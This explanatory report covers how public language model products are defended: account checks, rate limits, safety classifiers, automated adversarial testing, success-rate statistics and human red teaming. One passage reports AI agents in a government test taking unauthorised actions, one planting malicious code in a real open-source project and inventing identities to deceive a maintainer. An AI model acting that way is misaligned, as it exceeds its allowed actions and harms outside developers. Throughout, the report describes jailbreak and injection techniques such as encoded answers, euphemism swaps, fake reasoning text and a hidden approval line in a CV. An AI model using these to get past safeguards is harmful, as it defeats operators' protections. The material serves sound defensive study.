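# Protecting public language model products: adversarial prompt testing, red teaming, bug bounties and query limits

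## What a public language model product has to withstand

Companies offer language models, which are programs that continue text, to the public through websites, apps and APIs (connections through which other firms' software sends requests). Anyone with an account can type whatever they like. Most people want help with a letter or a spreadsheet, but some try to obtain things the company has decided to withhold, such as working malware or advice on biological weapons. Companies defend against these attempts in four main ways. They run automated tests with hostile prompts, ask people to attack the system and report what they find (red teaming), pay outsiders who report flaws (bug bounties), and cap how much one user may send in a given time (rate limits).

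All of these apply to a product, which includes both a model and the protections around it. In June 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released one model under two names. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. The next version, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes, came out in the same two forms. What an attacker can get out of such a model depends heavily on the protections around it.

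A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets it to produce output its safeguards were meant to block. Suppose a publisher's reading assistant must never reveal how a novel ends. It refuses when a reader asks outright, but gives away the ending when the reader asks for a sample answer to an exam question about the last chapter. This is a narrow jailbreak if it works for only one novel, and a universal one if it works for the whole catalogue. Universal jailbreaks worry developers most because the attacker does not have to start again with each request. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) mentions one that drew help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol, then the flagship model of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, though it expected people to find many minor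 jailbreaks and some narrow harmful ones.

### One request, layer by layer

**The account check** comes first. The operator can look at who is asking and what the account has done before, then turn away a banned user or give a vetted one more freedom. OpenAI reserves its most sensitive cybersecurity and biology functions for users it has verified. *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that OpenAI also applies a stricter refusal policy to accounts it rates as higher risk. The check is limited by what the operator knows about its users. On June 12, 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The public did not regain access to Fable 5 until July 1.

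A **rate limit** counts requests or tokens (the word fragments that models process) and holds back any above a set number. It ignores content, so a hundred requests for malware use the same allowance as a hundred requests for recipes of the same length, and a single well-made hostile prompt does not trigger the limit.

**The input classifier** is the first layer that deals with the text itself. A safety classifier is a separate, usually smaller model that reads requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. The reading assistant might have one that checks each message for attempts to learn an ending. Such filters help against blunt requests and known attack patterns. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) warns that obfuscation or indirect phrasing often gets past them, and that a user can spread a harmful purpose over several messages, so a filter also needs the conversation history.

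*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) describes an initial design in which a classifier decided which requests needed any defence. The classifier cleared 116 of 300 harmful requests as safe, and those reached the model unprotected. This 39% of requests accounted for 73% of the successful attacks. The revised design applied the input defence to every request and added a check on the answer.

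Classifiers also produce false positives, which are harmless requests that a safeguard blocks or flags, as when the reading assistant turns away someone who wants to know how to end a thank-you letter. Anthropic deliberately accepts many of these. It sets Fable 5's classifiers to block some requests that are probably innocent, a "safety margin" that makes it harder for a disguised harmful request to get through. Its July 2026 account of those classifiers lists debugging and secure coding among the uses it does not mean to block but sometimes will. The user may still get an answer, because Fable 5 hands certain high-risk requests to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

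Developers also train the model itself to refuse harmful requests, using feedback from people or from other models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper about Google's Gemini models, calls this training the first line of defence but says it is not yet robust enough to prevent all misuse. Separate monitors on inputs and outputs are now standard for the leading models. *SoK* (2025), an academic survey of attacks and defences, finds that increasing a model's size alone does not consistently make it more robust.

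Researchers measure how well a layer holds by its attack success rate, which is commonly counted either per forbidden request or per attempt. Suppose a tester tries to get the endings of 20 novels, makes five attempts at each, and gets four endings, each on only one attempt. The tester has succeeded on 20% of the requests and 4% of the attempts. Both figures are correct, so a company's published rate is of little use to a reader who doesn't know how it was counted.

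OpenAI tests trained refusal with the outer layers switched off. On its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refused 91.5% of the hostile prompts, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The gap probably overstates the progress. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), attacker models wrote these prompts specifically to break earlier GPT models, so the earlier models were bound to do badly. However, half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in producing Astra's training data, so Astra's score reflects more than memory of that data.

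**The output classifier** checks the answer, so it can catch harmful content even when the question looked innocent. For higher-risk uses of Astra, classifiers monitor the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it writes. If these suggest that harmful content is coming, the product stops sending text to the user while another check decides whether to block the answer or let it continue. OpenAI also runs a two-step monitor on all conversations. A fast classifier picks out those that touch on biology or cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model blocks the answers it places in a high-risk category.

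A harmful answer can look harmless without the request that prompted it. Anthropic's testers got a model to write "food flavorings" wherever it meant chemical reagents, so a classifier given only the answer had little evidence of harm. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes an "exchange" classifier, built in response, that evaluates the answer together with the request. In tests by human attackers, it cut successful jailbreaks by more than half but increased compute use by 50%. Anthropic therefore added an initial check on the model's activations, which uses very little compute, and sends only the exchanges it flags to the exchange classifier.

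Measurements of this layer are among the better evidence that classifiers are worth having. Anthropic's first generation cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%, but it used 23.7% more computing and raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. The newer system adds about 1% to computing, and in a month of real traffic it refused 0.05% of harmless queries. Anthropic measured its own product, and the results cover the dangers its classifiers target, chiefly weapons, so they do not apply to every kind of forbidden output.

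**The review of logs** happens after the answer has gone out, so it cannot block that answer. It can reveal patterns over time, such as a user who splits a harmful project into steps that each look permissible and spreads them over several sessions or accounts. OpenAI sends accounts that cross a risk threshold to deeper automated review and sometimes to a person, and it can then restrict or ban them. Firms that build on its API can attach an identifier for each of their own users, so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the firm's other customers. Log review also depends on keeping the data. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* defends a rule that the company keep Fable customers' data for 30 days, and concedes that the rule causes real problems with those customers.

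With this many layers, people can disagree about whether a jailbreak has happened. Shortly after Fable 5's launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it by prompting. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that the company denied it was a real jailbreak and pointed to its classifier system. Getting dangerous material past every layer is much harder than getting an odd answer out of the model.

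### Threats that are not jailbreaks

In a jailbreak the user is the attacker. In a prompt injection the user may be the victim: someone places hostile instructions in text that the model will read, such as a web page or an email, so that it acts against its user or operator. The UK National Cyber Security Centre's David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a recruiter who has a model score CVs. One candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model complies. The candidate never had an account with the service, and the request came from an honest customer, so neither the account check nor the rate limit had anything to act on. (OpenAI uses the term more broadly and includes users who try to override a developer's instructions directly.)

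Ordinary software flaws are in the code around the model. A faulty login page or a bug that exposes other customers' conversations would be just as serious on a site without AI. Companies have long had channels for reporting such flaws, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from theirs.

Distillation copies a model by collecting many of its answers and training another model on them. Each question may be harmless, so a filter for harmful content has little to catch, and the volume of requests is a better clue. According to Axios, Fable 5 also sends suspected distillation requests to the weaker model.

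Every answer uses computing time, so a script that continuously sends long requests can cost the operator a lot of money or slow the service for everyone else, even if the model never produces forbidden text.

### Why a jailbreak is not like a software bug

A conventional software bug can usually be reproduced with the same input, traced to a faulty piece of code and fixed by rewriting that code. In SQL injection, for example, an attacker types database commands into a web form. Programmers prevent this by sending the program's commands and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command. David C argues that prompt injection may never have a fix of this kind, because a language model does not separate instructions from data but predicts the likely next token from all the text so far. He thinks designers can make attacks less likely and limit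 the damage, and that they should not use a language model where the remaining risk is too great.

Jailbreaks have the same cause. According to the Georgetown research centre CSET, these models are shaped by data rather than a programmer's logic, which makes their weaknesses hard to pin down and often easy to exploit. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the product normally picks among them partly at random, so a prompt that is refused once may work later. Repeating an attack therefore raises the chance that it succeeds at least once. Gray Swan, a firm that tests AI systems, ran prompt injections against Astra with its safeguards on and estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts at a given scenario would work. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 27.0%. OpenAI can fairly call that an improvement, but by the standards of ordinary software security the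 flaw would not count as fixed.

A repair therefore makes a failure less likely. In the report behind the June shutdown, researchers at Amazon had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing. Anthropic responded by training a new classifier, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. Anthropic also mentions changes to training and to the standing instructions a deployed model receives, but none of these methods removes a flaw outright, as deleting a faulty line of code can.

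The same jailbreak can also work on products from different companies. In April 2025 the CERT Coordination Center, which has coordinated fixes for software flaws since 1988, published *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks*. Almost the same wording worked on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and several other services. When a software flaw affects many products, it is typically because they share a component, and correcting that component can fix them all. Here each company had to adjust its own system. The Chinese developer DeepSeek replied that the finding was a "traditional jailbreak attack" and not an architectural vulnerability. That distinction is reasonable, but it leaves open what a form designed for software bugs should record for a jailbreak.

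### What each measure can do

Automated tests, red teaming and bug bounties find weaknesses, but they protect users only once the developer fixes those weaknesses. Until then, an attacker who finds the same weakness can exploit it. A rate limit doesn't fix weaknesses, but it restricts how many queries an attacker can send during an attack.

| Threat | Automated prompt tests | Red teaming | Bug bounty | Rate limit |
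|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | Finds | Finds | Finds, if the rules admit jailbreaks | Slows repeated attempts; does nothing against a prompt that works first time |
| Prompt injection | Finds | Finds | Finds, if the rules admit it | Slows an attacker's rehearsals; does nothing in the victim's session |
| Ordinary software flaw | Does nothing | Finds, if the exercise includes the surrounding software | Finds | Does nothing about the flaw |
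| Copying the model through its answers | Does nothing | Finds gaps in detection, if the exercise includes them | Does nothing in most cases | Slows |
| Running up the operator's bill | Does nothing | Finds ways round the limits, if the exercise includes them | Finds software flaws that defeat the limits | Slows, and caps the cost per account |

The rehearsals in the prompt injection row can expose an attack early. David C expects that an attacker will usually have to refine an injection before it works, and he advises operators to log failed calls to tools and outside services because a run of failures can reveal these attempts.

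## Automated adversarial prompt testing

A developer can test its product against attacks before release. Software writes or selects hostile prompts, sends thousands of them to the product and scores the answers. The developer can repeat the test after every change to the model or its filters.

### The test loop

The developer first chooses the forbidden requests. For the reading assistant, these might be plain questions about the endings of 200 novels. If the list includes a request that isn't actually forbidden, the test will count any answer to it as a successful attack. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a published set of 160 "harmful" prompts, one of which asked for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that complying would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten prompts on political activities.

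Software then turns each request into many adversarial variants. It can translate, reword or encode the request, wrap it in role-play, spread it over several messages, or combine these changes. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, built the test for Anthropic's first classifiers this way. They tried the variants on a version of the model trained to answer everything, and discarded any that still failed to get a harmful answer. Without that check, a test fills up with garbled prompts that would fail even against a model with no defences.

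The developer runs the surviving variants on the full product, including its filters, because the code connecting its parts can fail too. During Anthropic's bounty on an early version, an implementation error let testers receive up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. The classifier can also stop an answer too late. In a set of 10,000 attack outputs, Sharma and colleagues cut the answers off where the output classifier would have stopped them, and found that 117 had already revealed harmful information.

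Next, a judge decides which attacks worked. A crude judge looks for stock refusal phrases and counts every other answer as a success. Sharma and colleagues used a language model to grade answers against a marking scheme for each question, based on the unrestricted model's answers. Before grading, another model translated coded answers into plain English. An attack succeeded if the answer covered at least a quarter of the topics in the unrestricted answers, including at least two harmful ones, and passed a final check that it addressed the original question.

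The developer then compares the result with the previous version's, using the same prompts and the same judge. If the product has become weaker, the developer can delay the release, or retrain the model, adjust a filter and test again. An overall attack success rate of 4% can hide a serious weakness, because it may come from nineteen kinds of attack that each work 1% of the time and a twentieth that works 61% of the time. Sharma and colleagues therefore recommend regression tests, which repeat known attacks to check whether a new version has become especially vulnerable to one of them. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company ran such tests on GPT-6 Astra with jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and added new rounds with its latest automated attackers.

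### Fixed sets and model-written attacks

A fixed test set gives every model version the same prompts, so it is easy to run and good for spotting changes. It becomes less useful over time because developers train against the attacks they know, and their models eventually pass nearly all of them. GPT-5.6 Sol scores above 97% on several of OpenAI's older prompt injection tests, which leaves little room to measure further improvement. A set assembled from published attacks may also cover fewer kinds of attack than its size suggests. According to *SoK*, most published jailbreak methods still rely heavily on human-devised strategies, which tend to reuse a few patterns.

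Alternatively, a model can write new attacks. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang et al., 2022) used one language model to generate test questions for another and a classifier to score the replies. It also trained the attacking model by reinforcement learning, with the classifier's score as the reward. Current systems keep this basic design but use much more computing power and let the attacker revise its prompts based on the replies.

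OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacker trained in this way, mainly for prompt injection. Each training scenario specifies what the attacker controls, such as the body of an email or part of a file, and what counts as success. GPT-Red earns a reward when it causes a valid failure. The defending models train at the same time and earn rewards for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task. As they improve, old attacks stop working and GPT-Red has to find new ones. An early version found a class of attack OpenAI calls "Fake Chain-of-Thought", in which the injected text imitates the model's own reasoning. These attacks worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

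OpenAI trained its testing model, GPT-Red, with as much computing power as some of its largest post-training runs, which few companies could match. It keeps the model internal because a public release would give attackers a very good tool.

### How precise is a success rate?

If *s* attacks succeed out of *n*, the attack success rate is

p = s / n

and its standard error, which estimates how much the rate would vary from one random sample of *n* attacks to another, is

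SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

A 95% interval runs from about 1.96 standard errors below the measured rate to 1.96 above it.

Anthropic's first classifiers cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. For a test of 10,000 synthetic prompts, the standard error at 4.4% is √(0.044 × 0.956 / 10,000), or about 0.2 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 4.0% to 4.8%. Sharma and colleagues describe a held-out set of 5,681 attempts, made with transformations absent from the classifiers' training data. At the same success rate, a set of that size gives a slightly wider interval of 3.9% to 4.9%.

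Even this interval is too narrow, because the formula assumes independent attempts, and all the attempts in this test were variants of just ten questions about chemical weapons, an average of 568 per question. If one question is easy to disguise, hundreds of attempts may succeed together. For groups of *m* attempts with a correlation *r* between attempts in the same group, the standard error grows by a factor of about √(1 + (m − 1)r). A correlation of only 0.05 would make the standard error more than five times as large and widen the interval to between 1.5% and 7.3%. The true correlation is unknown, but questions differ a lot in difficulty. The bounty received over 30 reports of success on the easiest of its ten questions and four on the hardest. A test with 500 questions and ten variants of each would give more information about the product than one with ten questions and 500 variants of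 each, though both send 5,000 prompts.

No version of the interval covers kinds of attack that are missing from the test set. It describes the results to expect from more prompts drawn from the same source. Suppose the reading assistant gives away any ending when someone asks in verse, and none of the 10,000 test prompts is in verse. The test can still return 4.4% with the same interval, and adding another 90,000 prose prompts would narrow the interval without revealing the flaw.

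Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic included some entirely new jailbreaks and some aimed specifically at classifiers, so their test was harder than one that reused the training data. Further testing still found two families of attack that got past the same kind of defence. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one that scatters a harmful request through harmless-looking material for the model to reassemble, and another that disguises the answer.

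### When the judge is wrong

A judge can miss a real success or count a harmless answer as one. Chouldechova and colleagues set out how these errors change the measured rate. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. On average, the test will then report

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

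False alarms matter most when the true success rate is low, because nearly all the answers are then failures that the judge might count as successes. The figures below are for a hypothetical judge that correctly labels 90% of successes and mislabels 2% of failures as successes.

| True success rate | Measured rate |
|---|---|
| 86% | 77.7% |
| 4.4% | 5.9% |
| 1% | 2.9% |
| 0.1% | 2.1% |

If a developer cut the true rate tenfold, from 1% to 0.1%, the measured rate would fall only from 2.9% to 2.1%, and the developer might reasonably conclude that the work had achieved little. Almost all of the remaining measured rate would come from the judge's mistakes.

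The same arithmetic can estimate the true rate behind Anthropic's 4.4%. If the judge recognised 90% of successes and wrongly counted 3% of failures as successes, the true rate was about 1.6%. If it raised no false alarms but missed a fifth of the successes, the true rate was 5.5%. Both values lie well outside the interval of 4.0% to 4.8%, so ordinary judge error can matter more than sampling error.

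Human reviewers can correct some of the judge's errors. The held-out test produced about 250 apparent successes, a rate of 4.4%, and a small team could read them all to remove the false alarms. The team would also need to read a sample of the other 5,400 or so answers to find harmful ones that the judge missed.

Errors that differ between products are worse because they can reverse a ranking. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly. Its errors run in different directions for the two systems, so the measured rates are 60% and 46%. They also cite a study whose judges often mistook a safe style of answer peculiar to Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models. They recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each model and each kind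 of attack.

An attacker that learns from a score may also learn to fool the scorer. In the bounty on Anthropic's classifiers, some people scored well with very long answers that touched on enough topics to satisfy the marking scheme. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found that one of their automated attackers also raised its score this way, by repeating a string many times, which makes a model likely to echo it however good the defence is. They therefore checked their successful attacks by hand.

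A jailbreak that gets a model to comply may also make its answers less accurate, and so less useful to an attacker. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two jailbreaks to Claude Opus 4 on a set of difficult science questions, its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. A judge that checks only for compliance would miss this drop. Still, the drop varies so much between attacks that relying on it for protection would be unwise.

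### Attacks designed for the defence

Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, criticised how developers usually test their defences. Most run a fixed list of old attacks, or a generic attack program with little computing power. A real attacker can use an adaptive attack, which means studying the defence first and continuing to adjust the attack.

Researchers attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks or prompt injections, using four versions of the same loop: propose a prompt, score the result, keep the promising candidates and revise them. In the first version, a language model trained by reinforcement learning proposed the prompts. In the second, a language model mutated the best earlier attempts. The third used the target model's gradients, and the fourth was a public competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

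Most of the defences had originally reported success rates near zero. The automated attacks produced these:

| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart from real instructions | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt found by optimisation | 96% to 98% |
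| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on known attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on known attacks | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on known attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter the text with a separate detector | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters the text with a separate detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text stops a model from repeating a secret key | Every case tested |
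| MELON | Runs the task again without the user's request and compares the actions | 76%; 95% if the attacker knows the design |

MetaSecAlign shows how much the choice of test matters. Its developers reported that the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a standard test for models that use tools, succeeded 2% of the time. Nasr and colleagues used tasks from the same test but replaced the fixed attacks with ones found by their own search.

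These results are strong evidence against trusting a near-zero attack success rate from a fixed test, but weaker evidence about what an attacker could do to a commercial service. The researchers put no tight limit on computing because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all. Their reinforcement learning attacker had 32 sessions of five rounds for each task, or 160 tries. The search attacks on the detectors had access to the detector's confidence score, which a public product need not reveal. Apart from Google's proprietary Model Armor, the detectors were small classifiers. The study did not include Anthropic's much larger ones, so the 90% figure cannot be assumed to apply to them. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

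They also argue that a model gains little from training on a fixed set of attacks. In earlier work on image recognition, models became meaningfully robust only when the attacks were optimised during training. OpenAI moves towards this approach with GPT-Red, which trains against defender models that are also learning, then supplies attacks for training the public models.

GPT-Red also casts doubt on the finding that people beat automated attackers, at least for prompt injection. On a selection of tasks from the 2025 study, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded on every task. In OpenAI's later test against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red found successful injections in 84% of scenarios and human red teamers in 13%. The two tests used different tasks and pooled people's efforts differently, so the 69% and 84% figures aren't directly comparable.

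### Why published rates rarely compare

OpenAI reports a 0.05% success rate for GPT-Red when it plays the user and attacks GPT-5.6 Sol directly. Attacks hidden in emails, web pages or tool results succeeded more often. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives average success rates of 3.77% for Sol and 2.94% to 3.32% for two other GPT-5.6 models. The first section of this report gives two more failure rates for Sol, and the four rates differ widely.

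| Test of GPT-5.6 Sol | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Direct injections by GPT-Red | Attempts that succeed | 0.05% |
| OpenAI's indirect injections | Attempts that succeed, on average | 3.77% |
| Gray Swan's injections | Estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts at a scenario | 27.0% |
| OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreaks, outer layers off | Prompts that the model does not refuse | 41% |

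These figures may all be correct, since the lowest comes from an attacker whose prompts OpenAI had used to train the model, and the highest from prompts written to break earlier GPT models. As TechRepublic points out, OpenAI's percentages measure success in its test environments, not the probability of a breach in real use.

Results are even harder to compare between companies. The consultancy Digital Applied (2026), citing the system card for Claude Fable 5, reports that adaptive injections in coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time, against 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8, in a test with 200 attempts per scenario. This is good evidence that Fable 5 resists the attacks in this test better than Opus 4.8 does. But its 0.41% can't be compared directly with GPT-5.6 Sol's 3.77%, because Anthropic and OpenAI used different attackers and different tasks.

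Research papers also sometimes compare success rates that were measured differently. Chouldechova and colleagues describe one study that reported 89% success for its new jailbreak method and 31% for an older one. The new method counted as successful if any of 392 answers to a request was harmful, while the older method was judged on a single answer.

The choice of prompts can change an attack's success rate just as much. In Sharma and colleagues' tests, synthetic attacks succeeded 86% of the time against the model without classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. On a sample of prompts from the bounty, attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against a model with ordinary safety training, and classifiers reduced this to 0.5%. Many people in the bounty had softened their questions to get past the filters, so even a model trained to answer everything produced a harmful enough answer only 16%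 of the time. Classifiers reduced the two success rates by similar proportions, about 95% and 96%, although the two tests used different versions of the classifiers.

A shared test avoids some of these problems. MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops common benchmarks, tested 39 models in ordinary use and again under jailbreak attack, and all of them did worse under attack. It reports the difference as a "resilience gap", which at least compares each model with itself. A common benchmark still needs new attacks from time to time, or developers will learn to pass it.

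### The matching test on harmless requests

A filter that blocks every message has an attack success rate of zero, so developers also need to test filters on harmless requests and consider the two results together. Sharma and colleagues' first prototype resisted attacks well but refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's public website, which is too much for a commercial product.

The improved version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 conversations. These added refusals are unlikely to be spread evenly across users. The model alone refused 3.6% of ordinary users' harmless chemistry questions, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. The classifiers also wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style test, but 26% of those in GPQA, which is much more difficult. A research chemist might therefore run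 into the filter every day, while someone asking about a recipe would hardly notice it. The two additional models that read the traffic increased computing by 23.7%.

The fairest way to compare classifiers is to set them to the same refusal rate. Cunningham and colleagues set each candidate's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, then tested it on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human attacks. A probe, which is a very simple classifier that uses the main model's activations, let through about 1.4% of attacks. It did nearly as well as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, and added almost no computation. Combining the two worked better than using either alone, partly because they made different mistakes. The team chose the weighting between them on the test data, which slightly inflates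 the result, but equal weights worked almost as well. The test also didn't include attacks adapted to the new system.

In the production version, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier. Cunningham and colleagues compared it with its predecessors on cost and refusals:

| System | Computing cost, first system = 100 | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| First-generation design | 100 | 0.073% |
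| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system without probe | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Production system | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The saving in computing is large, but the improvement in refusals is smaller than Anthropic's summary suggests. Anthropic reports an 87% drop by comparing the new rate of 0.05% with the 0.38 percentage points from 2025. Compared with the first-generation design's rate of 0.073% in the table, the drop is about a third, and the production system refuses slightly more than the two designs just before it. The smaller drop is the better estimate of the new design's effect because the 2025 classifiers used different rules and thresholds. The table's rates also include any refusals of real attacks, so the share of harmless queries refused may be lower.

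## Red teaming by people

Companies also have people attack their products, in red-teaming exercises. An automated attacker searches only the part of a product that its designers point it at, but a person can switch targets during the exercise, for example from a filter that looks solid to a login page that looks weaker. The practice came to AI from military war games by way of cybersecurity. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, few people in AI knew of red teaming unless they had worked in the military or in security. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time.

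### How an exercise runs

The organisers begin with a threat model, which sets out who might attack, how, and what damage would follow. Microsoft's red team, in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), uses a five-part scheme: the system, the actor, the techniques, the weakness and the impact. The actor does not have to be hostile, since an ordinary user can get a harmful answer by accident.

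The reading assistant faces threats from a curious reader who wants a single ending and from a website that wants to publish the ending of every novel in the catalogue. The website would need a universal jailbreak that keeps working. OpenAI reasoned similarly about GPT-5.6. A serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, and an attacker who needed a new jailbreak for each one would need more resources and get worse results. OpenAI therefore had its private testing firms look mainly for universal jailbreaks. This focus is sensible for large attacks, but it leaves testers less time to look for narrow jailbreaks that yield one damaging answer.

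Next the organisers choose attackers whose skills fit the threat. In May 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. Its team combined specialists in AI attacks with specialists in biosecurity. Such a team needs biosecurity knowledge to judge whether an attack has succeeded, because it must be able to tell a workable laboratory method from nonsense.

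The attackers also need access, and how much they get varies a lot. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists what UK AISI received: unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the model with certain guardrails removed, the internal policy on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also switched off account bans for the testers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) explains that unprotected versions let testers develop an attack on a model with no defences, then refine it against stronger and stronger ones. Testers with this much access find more flaws per hour, but their results are a weaker guide to how long an outsider would need.

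Exercises can last weeks or months. Four private firms tested GPT-5.6 for more than a month, starting on June 3, 2026. The 2025 work on biological misuse ran from May until the release of GPT-5 in August, with roughly weekly meetings.

The two sides need to agree on what counts as success before testing starts. For GPT-5.6, a technique had to produce forbidden answers on several examples, and OpenAI graded those answers against a marking scheme. Techniques that passed went on to longer tests to check whether the jailbroken model could still complete a task. The reading assistant's owner might ask for one technique that obtains the correct endings of ten novels chosen by someone other than the attacker.

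Finally, the testers hand over a full record of each attack so that the developer can reproduce it, fix the weakness and let them try again. The UK institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports in 2025. Some led to engineering fixes, some to changes in how OpenAI enforced its policies, and some to further training of the classifiers.

The final retest is easily missed when a launch date is close. The Decoder reports that the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied for the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked.

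### Who does the attacking

| Attackers | Usual access | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own team | Everything, from the first prototype | Knows the product and can press for repairs | Works for the company that wants to launch |
| Contractors | Feedback from the safeguards, sometimes unprotected models | Experience from several launches | The developer is the client and sets the success criterion |
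| Government institutes | Often as deep as the developer allows anyone outside | Expertise in national security, and no product to sell | Can test before release only if the developer agrees |
| Open contests | A simulated product with its guardrails on | Many people with different ideas | Prize rules influence what people look for |

A developer can use several kinds of red teaming at once. In Anthropic's experience, public bug bounties bring in many varied findings, while expert teams find subtler attacks that require deep technical knowledge.

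Contractors who return for each launch already know the product's policies and safeguards, so they need little time to get started. But they may also test in the same ways each time, a risk OpenAI doesn't discuss.

Red teaming AI agents, models that act through tools such as a browser, can endanger outsiders. In a 2026 test by the UK institute, agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, and 17 of those actions involved Claude Mythos 5. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, reports that one agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. A person rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm. The institute had deliberately left internet access on and the developer's cyber safeguards off. Anthropic afterwards paused some external cyber evaluations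 and tightened its containment.

### What people find that automated tests miss

In July 2025, a team at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) attacked ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses the web and operates a computer for its user. The team found two conventional software flaws that at first seemed useless because of the product's other protections, but got past those protections by combining the flaws with a hijacking attack on the agent. An attacker could have controlled the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on websites where the user was logged in. The combined attack worked about half the time.

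A test that sends prompts and grades answers would have missed this attack, because half of it lay in the surrounding software. An ordinary security audit could have found the two flaws and dismissed them as harmless. CAISI needed people who understood both language models and software security, although they also used ChatGPT Agent itself to help search.

The UK institute found a similar but less dramatic weakness. Parts of OpenAI's product were configured so that harmful inputs or outputs could pass through without triggering moderation, because they never reached the classifier.

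People also notice what a filter accepts without checking. Government testers got material past Anthropic's early classifiers by falsely stating that a human had already reviewed it, and Anthropic patched that weakness. Another finding, a universal jailbreak that encoded the harmful exchange, led the company to restructure its safeguards, because patching that one technique would have left similar ones working.

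The GPT-5.6 tests allow a rough comparison of the two approaches. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. With the safeguards on, the best jailbreak it found let an attacker complete 10.0% of a set of cybersecurity tasks, and repairs reduced this to 0%. The UK institute nevertheless found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round of its testing, often within hours. These jailbreaks did not appear to weaken the model's abilities.

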